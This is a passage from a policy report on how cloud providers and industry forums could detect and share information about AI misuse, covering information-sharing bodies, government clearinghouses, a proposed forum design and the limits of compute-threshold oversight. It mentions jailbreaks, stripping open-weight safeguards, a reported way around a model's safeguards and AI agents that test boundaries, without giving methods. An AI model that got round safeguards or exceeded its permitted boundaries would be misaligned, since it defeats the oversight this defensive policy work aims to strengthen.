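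An annex on misuse by customers could work in the same way. One control might require an alert when an account switches on a model it has never used and its spending jumps. An auditor could test this with a dummy account, and the provider could publish the result in the CSA's STAR registry. Companies post either a self-assessment (level 1) or a certification or report from an outside auditor (level 2) there. Small providers already use such assessments to win business from cautious customers, so they would have a commercial reason to take part.

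Audits tend to confirm that a process exists without measuring how well it works. A provider could have an alert for stolen accounts, staff to read it and a written procedure, and still miss most thefts because it set the alert threshold too high. The CSA is a good place to agree on detection methods, but it works at the pace of published standards and would have to build a separate system to share a thief's IP address within minutes.

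### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum already has a confidential channel. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances that are "unique to frontier AI", according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum had spent a year working out the scope with members' experts and lawyers, and a new body might need about as long.

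The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out what members can share:

- Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. Members can share attackers' methods, threat indicators and information about who the attackers may be.
- Capabilities of concern include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously.

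A thief who uses stolen keys to reach a hosted model fits the second category. A paying customer who asks for phishing messages fits less well, unless the customer also uses a jailbreak. A fraudster who runs an open-weight model on a rented server probably falls outside the agreement, because neither the model nor the fraud is unique to frontier AI.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, such as questions about viruses that a medical researcher or a terrorist might ask. The Forum says this helped members make their models safer, but it gives no numbers and does not say whether any member closed an account because of another member's warning. Publishing this information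 would be a modest step, and without it outsiders cannot verify the benefit.

The clearest report of members sharing information about misuse comes from April 2026. *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post that cites Bloomberg, says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging detection methods and information on breaches of their terms of service to stop Chinese developers from copying their models through distillation. So competitors can share this kind of information. But distillation threatens their own businesses, which gives them a stronger motive to share than a scam against strangers would.

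*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) lists the Forum's six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also the three largest cloud providers, so the Forum already covers most of the cloud market by revenue. Oracle, CoreWeave, Lambda and the hundreds of smaller firms that rent out accelerators are not members. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, which would add developers rather than cloud providers.

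Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than building new institutions. That advice favours his own organisation, but the agreement took a year to draft, which supports his argument. He also wanted clearer guidance on antitrust and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies give the government voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends bringing in people from cybersecurity, where sharing threat intelligence is a more mature practice.

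### Two groups that work in the open

Companies including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI founded the Coalition for Secure AI in July 2024, under the standards body OASIS Open. Its members write guidance on subjects such as checking where a model's software and data came from, preparing security teams for AI-assisted attacks, and designing secure agents. The CSAI Foundation became a partner in 2026 and will contribute to the coalition's technical steering committee, according to BriefGlance's *Cloud Security Alliance Launches Foundation to Secure Agentic AI Ecosystems*.

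The coalition could put a tested detection method into a common technical format, so that a small provider could install an alert that Google wrote. It is poorly suited to sharing secrets because it does most of its work in public. Like the CSA, it also concentrates on defending companies' AI systems.

SAFE is closer to what a forum on misuse would need, though it is still a proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations led by Nvidia, published the plan on 4 August 2026 with the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a draft under which companies would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE would promptly notify any organisation affected. SAFE could then publish detection rules and reusable tests, and no single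 vendor could control its findings.

Its main subject is AI agents that do things they shouldn't. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, told Muncaster that near misses would be the most valuable reports, because nobody hears about an agent that tests a boundary and fails. The same is true of misuse. If a provider catches a thief in the first ten minutes, there is no large bill or news story, but the thief may try the same method on another provider that afternoon.

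### What the US government has built so far

Cloud providers share little about flaws in their own services, which suggests that sharing information about their customers will be harder still. In a March 2026 brief for the Atlantic Council, Sara Ann Brackett found that community and industry efforts on cloud vulnerabilities "remain fragmented and voluntary". Providers generally do not disclose flaws that require no action from customers. Nobody systematically checks whether a flaw in one cloud also exists in others, although providers often use the same open-source software. Volunteers and companies have built a public database of cloud flaws and a common format for security notices, but they can't make providers take part.

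Brackett was writing about weaknesses in the providers' own security, so her finding is only indirect evidence about misuse by customers. But the incentives are similar, because in both cases a provider that shares information may embarrass itself while other companies get much of the benefit. She also warned that newer AI clouds may lack the mature security teams of the largest providers, which is a good reason to include the newer clouds in a forum.

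One of her recommendations was to set up the AI-ISAC. An information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, is a non-profit through which companies in one industry exchange warnings about security threats. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one on AI. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the White House's cyber director were supposed to create it. In February 2026 a CISA official, Nick Andersen, described the AI-ISAC as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would be finished, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

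The administration has since put more visible effort into a clearinghouse for software flaws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that an executive order of 2 June directed the Treasury to form it with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and CISA. The Treasury had not specifically asked Congress for money to run it. The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), AI developers and operators of essential services use it to tell each other about vulnerabilities and avoid duplicating work.

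If an AI model finds a fault in a hospital's database software, Gold Eagle can help the right people learn of it and decide how urgently to fix it. It has no obvious role when a cloud customer uses a model to write scam messages, because there is no faulty software to repair. *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (SC Media, 2026) reported that, at the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown, though the project could help organisations decide what to fix first.

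CISA would be the natural government partner for a misuse forum, but it has lost staff and influence. In May, an industry source told Axios that the agency was "at the table, not in the game" (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was missing from public discussion of a new White House task force on AI. That task force has a subcommittee on reporting and responding to incidents, and on 12 November it discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

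Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, wants to give CISA a larger role. It proposes treating AI companies, models and data centres as critical infrastructure, with CISA in charge of their cybersecurity (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The sector would then get federal help such as threat intelligence, often for free. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expected agencies to fight over who would lead.

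### Lessons from banking

US financial firms set up their own centre, FS-ISAC, in 1999, after a presidential directive encouraged each critical industry to do so. It has about 5,000 member firms in some 75 countries, from global banks to small credit unions. Members mark each report with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a common scale that runs from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone).

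The centre proved useful in 2012 and 2013, when hackers linked to Iran repeatedly flooded the websites of dozens of American banks with traffic. The hackers often moved from one bank to the next within days. Banks that had already been hit shared technical details of the attacks through FS-ISAC, so later targets could prepare their filters. Nobody can say exactly how much disruption this prevented. But the conditions favoured sharing, because one attacker was targeting many similar victims, with enough time between attacks for a warning to help.

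Despite the large group's success, eight of the largest banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, created a smaller centre in 2016 to work more closely with the government on risks to the whole financial system. Firms speak more freely among eight familiar companies than among thousands. A forum for cloud providers should plan for a similar smaller group, or its biggest members will create one elsewhere.

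Technology also cost more than expected. FS-ISAC and a large settlement company launched a system called Soltra in 2014 to exchange indicators automatically, then announced its closure two years later, before another firm bought it. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the government's own automated exchange had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one major contributor had stopped sharing. Sharing could fall in the same way in a forum that depends on AWS or Microsoft for most of its warnings.

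Legal protection is a recurring concern for these centres. Homeland Security recently revived a council in which infrastructure operators discuss threats with officials, but dropped the liability protection that members of the previous council had valued most. Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of the health sector's centre, criticised the omission in Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. The government's new clearinghouse also risks duplicating existing centres. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* notes that participants will have to work out how it fits with FS-ISAC.

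### Lessons from counter-terrorism

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a closer match in one respect, because its members share information about what their own users do. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017. When a member finds a terrorist video, it can add a hash of the video to a shared database. Other members compare new uploads with the hashes and decide for themselves whether to remove a match. By 2020 the database held about 300,000 hashes.

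GIFCT's hardest test came in March 2019, when a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, broadcast his attack on two mosques live on Facebook. Users edited and reposted the video so often that Facebook added hashes of more than 800 visually distinct versions to the group's database. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, 1.2 million of them at upload. The other 300,000 got through at first, even though Facebook had the best information about the video. Members later agreed on a procedure for alerting each other during an attack, and turned GIFCT into an independent organisation with its own staff.

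Hashes suit videos better than prompts. GIFCT's hashes still match a video after small changes, such as a slight crop, but a fraudster can word a request for the same scam message in thousands of ways. Hashes could work for jailbreaks that people copy word for word, and for known files of stolen keys. For most other misuse, providers would have to share patterns of behaviour, which are harder to compare and more likely to match innocent customers.

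Civil-liberties groups have criticised GIFCT since its early years because outsiders can't inspect its database. The forum publishes the number of hashes by category, but a journalist whose war footage has disappeared can't check whether a hash was responsible. Similar systems have removed legitimate content by mistake. In 2022 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, examined a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that Meta had wrongly added to its internal bank of banned images. Meta's systems then removed the cartoon automatically wherever it appeared. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won.

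GIFCT's founders also kept control of its board. WIRED reported in 2024 that TikTok had tried to join but failed to win the board's approval, even though it is one of the main places where terrorist videos could spread. The board may have had good reasons to hesitate over a Chinese-owned company, but several of the firms on it competed directly with TikTok. A misuse forum run by AWS, Microsoft and Google would likewise be suspected of shutting out competitors whenever it turned away a smaller cloud provider.

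### A design for a misuse forum

No candidate meets all six needs, but the CSA and the Frontier Model Forum have complementary strengths. The CSA could admit providers of any size, agree on methods and publish the results of audits. The Frontier Model Forum could open its confidential channel to cloud providers that pass a security check, including those that develop no models. Both already work with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. Using two hosts would require two sets of contracts, but would probably still take less work than setting up a new organisation.

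Any company that rents out accelerators or hosts models could join the forum if it named a security contact and agreed to investigate the warnings it received. If the forum employed 15 people at $300,000 each, including overheads, it would need $4.5 million a year. Ten large members paying $400,000 each and 100 small ones paying $5,000 each would cover this. No company would then provide more than 9% of the budget, so the forum could survive losing any one of them. An 11-member board could have four seats for large providers, four for small providers, and three for customers and independent experts, so that neither group of providers could win a vote alone.

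Small firms would need help as well as membership, because many have nobody who can adapt a complicated detection method to their systems. The forum's staff should therefore start with alerts that run on billing data, which every provider has.

The forum could build a shared test set so that members can check whether a detection method works before they rely on it. The set would contain artificial account histories, some innocent and others modelled on real cases such as stolen keys or requests split between accounts. Each provider would run its own detector on them and report how many misusers it caught and how many innocent accounts it flagged. No real customer's data would leave the provider. The forum should keep part of the set secret and replace it regularly, or members could tune their detectors to the test.

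Most of the histories would have to come from innocent accounts, because it takes many of them to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is low. If a detector flags none of *n* innocent accounts, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. (This limit is the rate *p* at which there is a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.) If it flags none of 300 innocent accounts, the rate could still be 1%, or 1,000 false alarms at a provider with 100,000 customers. With 30,000 accounts, the limit falls to 0.01%, or ten false alarms.

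Artificial histories are never quite like real ones, and criminals will invent methods that the test doesn't include. A good score would show only that a detector can catch known kinds of misuse, so members would also have to compare the score with what they find in practice.

**Tiers of confidentiality.** Members would share more if they could choose who sees each item. The forum could adapt the banks' colour labels.

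| Tier | What it contains | Who sees it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | General methods and yearly results | Everyone | Permanently |
| Members | Tested detection rules, without each provider's alarm levels | All members, including small ones | Until a yearly review |
| Restricted | Threat indicators and working jailbreaks | Members that can act on them and keep them secure | 90 days unless somebody renews them |
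| Case | Facts that could identify a customer | Named staff at the providers affected | Until the case closes |

Software would have to deliver restricted-tier information within minutes, while information for the members' tier could wait for a monthly meeting. The forum would keep no general list of banned customers. A provider that received a warning would investigate for itself and, if it found the warning was wrong, send a correction to everyone who had received it.

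**A yearly public report.** The Frontier Model Forum's update contains no figures, so it tells outsiders little. A better report would give how many members joined and how many contributed, the typical delay between a discovery and a warning, how many accounts members suspended as a result, and how many of those suspensions they later reversed. It could give results on the shared test as a range, such as the best, middle and worst scores, without naming providers, because identifying the weakest would show criminals which one to use. An outside auditor could check a sample of restricted entries for errors, which would address part of the criticism of GIFCT.

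**A route to government.** Members would pass signs of cyberattacks to CISA, software flaws to Gold Eagle, and threats to life directly to the police. CISA's playbook for voluntary reports about AI incidents explains what the agency does with the information and which protections apply (CISA, 2025). Because CISA is currently weak, the forum should also have contacts at the FBI and at least one cybersecurity agency outside the United States. Threats from biological weapons would need a separate route, since the 2015 sharing law probably doesn't cover them.

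Officials should not have routine access to the restricted or case tiers. If they did, foreign customers would have reason to see the forum as a way for Washington to collect information about them, and foreign providers would be unlikely to join. If an official asked members to watch or refuse a particular customer, the forum would send the request to the providers concerned and count it in the yearly report. The providers would insist on whatever legal order applied.

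## Limits of relying on cloud providers for oversight

Even if providers shared everything they learned, they could act only on work that runs on their machines. Whether governments should hold them responsible for preventing misuse is a new case of an old legal question. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who neither commit a wrong nor mainly profit from it, but could have stopped it. Examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Kraakman called such third parties "gatekeepers", which has nothing to do with the EU's legal status for large platforms, and argued that making them police wrongdoing is likely to work only under four conditions:

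1. Penalties on the wrongdoers themselves do not deter enough serious misconduct.
2. The third parties lack sufficient reasons of their own to step in.
3. They can prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
4. The law can get them to do this at a reasonable cost.

Cloud providers meet each condition for some kinds of AI misuse, but they seldom meet all four for the same customer.

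### Where direct penalties fall short

A government can punish a large AI developer without a cloud provider's help, because the developer has offices, bank accounts and executives, and expects to be in business for years. Large developers can also report on themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company divides its compute, and announces a plan to give outside evaluators about the same access as its internal risk teams. If a law made false reports of this kind a serious offence, most large developers would probably obey it.

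Direct penalties work poorly against people whom courts can't reach, such as the members of Storm-2139 in Iran, and against companies with little to lose. A start-up with $20 million in assets can lose at most $20 million, whether its model does $50 million of damage or $50 billion. A fine also couldn't undo an epidemic that somebody started with a model's help.

The case for involving a third party, such as a cloud provider, in oversight is strongest for anonymous criminals, foreign groups and small companies that take large risks. But cloud providers know the most about large, well-known developers, which governments can already regulate directly.

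### Providers that profit from the customers they check

A legal duty to stop misuse would add little if cloud providers already had good reasons to stop it. They have fairly good reasons to stop account theft but much weaker ones to investigate a large customer that pays on time, so Kraakman's second condition, that private incentives are inadequate, generally holds for frontier training. But a provider that is reluctant to investigate may also do it badly once the law requires it.

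A modest penalty can deter a third party from assisting wrongdoing when it has much less at stake than the wrongdoer. An accountant who earns $200,000 from a client, for example, has little reason to risk a career over the client's $50 million fraud. Some cloud providers have far more at stake. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025. If Microsoft refused to host a training run and OpenAI's value fell by $10 billion as a result, Microsoft would lose about $2.7 billion on its shares, plus the revenue from hosting the run. A $100 million fine for failing to refuse would be too small to make refusal the better financial choice.

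An investor may still report problems at a company it funds. In June 2026, Amazon's chief executive told senior officials about a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, even though Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. But Amazon also sells its own Nova models, so outsiders can't tell how far it acted out of public spirit and how far out of rivalry. A provider that is both an investor and a competitor may be too lenient about one problem and too harsh about the next.

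US rules forbid auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit. A similar ban for cloud providers would stop Amazon and Google from checking Anthropic, and Microsoft from checking OpenAI, which would leave a large part of the world's frontier compute outside this oversight. A more practical rule would let these providers collect the records but leave decisions about companies they partly own to a regulator.

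The conflict is worst when the provider is also the developer. Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company should not be able to escape the rules by classifying its computing as internal. The law could require Google to keep the same records for Gemini as for a customer's model. But a Google compliance officer who found an unreported training run would have to stop a project that Google's leaders wanted, and there would be no outside provider to refuse to run it if the officer did not act.

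### Compute outside rented clouds

Kraakman's third condition is the hardest for cloud providers to meet, because misusers can avoid them in several ways. A developer with its own data centres doesn't need a provider, and a developer in another country can use a provider that follows different rules.

Chinese developers can build advanced models beyond the reach of American rules. A November report by the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) on US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models discusses developers including Zhipu, which is on the Entity List. A cloud provider following Egan and Heim's scheme would therefore have flagged Zhipu immediately. Yet in September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools without human help. It rated the model about level with Mythos Preview, which its American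 developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees' chairmen want restrictions on Chinese models, and the comparison came from a competitor, but the US standards agency NIST also called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

Once such a model is public, its users need far less compute than its developer did. The chairmen wrote that somebody could remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars. At $2 an hour per accelerator, $4,000 pays for eight accelerators for about ten days, an order that no provider would consider unusual.

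Some users don't need to rent hardware. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes and needs roughly eight H100s, which cost about $240,000 new, or $16 an hour to rent at the price above. Providers therefore matter more for the largest open-weight models, but only when users can't afford a server or don't want to host one.

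The House report also describes attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China with a DeepSeek model. A cloud provider could have interrupted the attacks only if the attacker was renting its machines, and even then it would have seen only a small customer running inference.

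Much of the lawful use of Chinese open-weight models goes through American providers. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists customer assistance, coding and stocktaking among the uses at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US providers' machines, and one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer, so there would be no invoice showing the model's origin. The hosting company may know only that Airbnb is running software on its machines. A company can also modify and rename a model before putting it into a product, which is why the House committees found this use hard to track.

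A user can spread inference across strangers' machines. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes networks such as Petals, which split a single request between computers in different places. It adds that many small deployments can add up to as much computing as one large one, though each is too small to notice. As a fallback, it proposes controlling the accelerators themselves, which would involve chipmakers more than cloud providers.

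### Why scale is a weaker signal than it was

Most proposals for cloud oversight use the size of a training run to decide which customers to scrutinize. That works if dangerous models always need enormous runs. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records. A rule with a threshold of 10²⁶, like the one in the US executive order of 2023, would have missed most of those models.

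The main reason is that developers keep finding better training methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this lowers the compute needed for a given level of ability. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one ability score per model, *C*, and related it to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much extra compute raises the score, and *b* is the quality of the training method. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way isolates *k*, which averaged 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so log *F* can fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168 ≈ 1.77 a year without lowering the score. Since e^1.77 is about 5.9, developers need about a sixth of the compute they needed a year earlier for the same ability.

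The table applies this estimate to a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today. It assumes a 90-day run on H100s at 40% of their peak speed, rented for $2 an hour each.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | $139 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | $23 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 | $3.9 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | $640,000 |

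In three years, a small GPU rental firm could host a job that previously only a few companies in the world could. But the estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got anything from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year, depending on which generation of Meta's models they used. They also had to assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones.

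A government can lower the threshold to keep up. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. McCandlish expected this threshold to cover more of Anthropic's own models than of most competitors', because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible, since Anthropic would bear much of the burden. But each time the threshold falls, providers have to check more customers, and more of them are harmless.

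Developers can also improve a model a lot after pretraining, the largest part of its training, in which it learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7). They were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but after the reinforcement learning that followed, they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Somebody who starts from an open-weight model doesn't have to do the pretraining, so the cloud provider sees only the smaller job that comes afterwards.

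The news worried some supporters of compute monitoring. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it very bad for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, and feared that unmonitored clusters might already be large enough to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models may not include the strongest. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods save a factor of three, so matching it would still take about 10²⁶. Nesov's reasoning is sound, but the numbers are an outsider's guesses, and the same comment halved an earlier estimate for another Claude model.

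A cloud provider that rents out raw machines can't run the tests AI developers have suggested for comparing models, because it would need access to the models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the idea but noted that perplexity doesn't reflect anything done after pretraining, and that scores from different companies are hard to compare because their data and ways of dividing up text differ. Anthropic would rather combine several tests of the finished model. If governments regulate models by what they can do, evaluators working inside the developers will do most of the work, while cloud providers will mainly help to find developers that nobody has evaluated.

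### Training across distant sites

Large training runs were also easy to notice because chips ordinarily exchange results at every step, which kept them all in one place. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, reduces this communication. Each site trains a full copy of the model on its own data for up to 500 steps. The sites then exchange the total changes in their parameters, combine them, and continue training from the result. Communicating once every 500 steps cuts the traffic 500-fold, with only a small loss of quality.

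*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported that Google had used a newer version of DiLoCo to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions. The links between regions carried two to five gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can often provide. In another test, models trained this way answered 64.1% of benchmark questions correctly, compared with 64.4% for models trained in the usual way. The same method would make it easier to split a run between several cloud companies, although Google owned all four sites and was not trying to hide the run, and 12 billion parameters is small by frontier standards.

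Training over the public internet, on computers owned by many people, is much harder. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that, at that speed, the ordinary method would take 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Using methods like DiLoCo, small companies have trained models with up to 40 billion parameters over the internet, but with about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models of 2025. The compute used in these projects has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Even if both trends continued, the projects would need five and a half years to catch up, and Epoch AI doubts that they can gather enough chips to do it this decade.

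They could pass a fixed threshold much sooner. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, twice the threshold Anthropic recommends. Slow connections would waste much of that computing power. A rough extrapolation by Epoch AI suggests that 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as an ordinary run for the same result. At that rate, the network would achieve about as much as an ordinary run of 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. It would also be hard to keep secret, because thousands of people would have to hear about it to join.

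*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, large runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that export controls would still be useful, because distributed runs still need chips. For ordinary commercial developers, one large site remains simpler. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* illustrates how a ten-gigawatt run could be spread over a dozen sites, but expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Developers that want to avoid detection will therefore have more and more ways to do so, even if those with no reason to hide remain easier to find.

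### Getting providers to do the job at reasonable cost

Kraakman's fourth condition depends partly on the penalty. Suppose a provider makes $1 million from a customer and faces a $1 billion fine if it misses a dangerous one. It will do better financially by refusing anyone whose chance of being dangerous is above one in a thousand, so almost all the customers it refuses near that level will be innocent. If the fine is only $2 million, the provider will accept customers who are 40% likely to be dangerous. Penalising a provider for skipping specific steps, such as identifying the owner or asking about a large order, is easier than penalising it for every bad outcome. The provider then has less reason to cut off innocent customers, but it may do only the required steps.

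A penalty is harder to design when several companies could have stepped in. A reseller may assume that the cloud provider has checked a customer, while the provider assumes the reseller has. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, studies the same problem in financial deals, where lawyers, accountants and banks each check part of the deal. The article compares these gatekeepers to people who jointly cause an injury, and suggests reforms that would compel them to cooperate. A cloud law could hold the reseller and the provider jointly responsible unless their contract assigns the checks to one of them.

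Somebody also has to check the providers. US banks must arrange independent tests of their controls against money laundering, and government examiners inspect them too. No similar system exists for clouds' oversight of AI. An audit could begin by accounting for the chips. Suppose a provider has bought 100,000 accelerators and its records show 70,000 rented out, 20,000 in use by its own researchers and 5,000 idle, which leaves 5,000 unaccounted for. Those 5,000 could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, enough to pass Anthropic's threshold. The auditor could compare the provider's list with the chipmaker's sales records and with the electricity meter, since 5,000 working H100s draw about seven megawatts. This is one of the few checks that cover the models Google, Meta and SpaceXAI train in their own data centres, because it also works for chips that a company keeps for its own use.

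Chip counts don't show whether a provider investigates its customers properly. To test this, an auditor could set up sham companies with hidden owners and have each request 5,000 accelerators. If the provider found the real owner in 15 of 20 cases, its success rate would be 75%, although with so few tests the true rate could be from about 51% to 91%. The auditor should report to the regulator and not depend on the provider for its next contract, or it will have the same conflict of interest as the provider.

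The public learns little about how cloud providers oversee their customers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest hosting companies to publish yearly figures on the content they remove. It requires yearly independent audits only of very large online platforms and search engines, and neither rule was meant for training runs. A useful yearly report would give the number of large customers the provider checked, the number it refused, the number of refusals it reversed, and how often governments asked it to act. It would also list the provider's shareholdings in its customers and name whoever checked the provider's own largest training runs. If a provider has only four or five frontier customers, readers could work out from some of these numbers which company it refused, so it might have to give the details to a regulator first and publish them a year or two later.

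### The conflict with competition policy

Competition authorities want customers to be able to leave a cloud provider easily, which is one purpose of the EU's recent decision on AWS and Azure. Oversight is simpler when customers can't leave, and when only a few providers exist. Suppose each provider has a 90% chance of recognising and refusing a dangerous customer, and the customer keeps trying until somebody accepts. If the providers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them refuse is:

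- 0.9³ ≈ 73% with three providers
- 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% with ten
- 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% with twenty

In practice, providers' mistakes would not be independent, because a convincing front company would fool many providers in the same way. The chance that every provider refuses a given customer would therefore fall more slowly as providers are added, but it would still fall.

The two policies conflict less than one would expect from these numbers. Rules that make it easier to switch providers do little for a frontier developer, which stays with its provider mainly because chips are scarce. Another part of the EU's decision should help oversight, because customers risk less by answering AWS's questions about a training run if AWS may not use what it learns from them to compete with them.

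New providers are a more serious problem for oversight, but keeping them out would be expensive. Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so if weaker competition raised prices by 1%, they would pay about $1.7 billion more every three months. It makes more sense to apply the same duties to every provider that accepts an order above a certain size. Banks in the EU have to help customers move their accounts, but the new bank still checks who they are. Cloud customers could likewise move freely, as long as the new provider finished its checks before giving them access to thousands of accelerators.

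Heim and colleagues expected their proposals to have little effect on competition, because they would cover only customers whose work costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. That expectation was reasonable in 2024 but will become less so as thresholds fall. To catch the $3.9 million run in the table above, a government would have to regulate many small providers, which can least afford the compliance costs.

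### What partial coverage can achieve

Oversight can be useful without being complete, which is the best reply to all these objections. Heim and colleagues present their scheme as an addition to rules on developers. Many misusers will choose the cheapest method, and cloud oversight can remove that option.

A group that wanted 5,000 H100s for 90 days to train a prohibited model could rent them at $2 an hour each, for a total of about $22 million. If every large provider refused, the group could buy the chips new for about $150 million, then find a building with seven megawatts of power and people to run it. It could recover part of the money by selling the chips afterwards, but it would first have to raise seven times the rental price. It would also need chip sellers, builders and a power company, any of which might ask questions. Renting from smaller or foreign providers would be cheaper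 than buying, but splitting the training run between them would make it slower and somewhat less efficient. A rich government could manage any of this, but a criminal group or a reckless start-up might well give up, or take long enough for the police to find it.

How much the reply covers depends on the kind of misuse:

| Misuse | Does cloud oversight make it harder? |
|---|---|
| Training a prohibited model on thousands of rented chips | Yes, for groups without their own data centres or a government's support |
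| Retraining a large open-weight model for cyberattacks | Only if the job is big enough to reach the threshold |
| Running an open-weight model on a few rented chips | Hardly, because other providers are easy to find |
| Running one on a computer the misuser owns | No |
| Misusing a hosted model or a stolen account | Yes, but through the host's own screening, which does not depend on scale |

A cloud provider's records can still help after the provider has failed to prevent misuse. If the police trace a scam to the internet address of a rented machine, the provider can tell them which account was using the machine and who paid for it. A careful criminal will have paid with a stolen card, but many criminals are not that careful.

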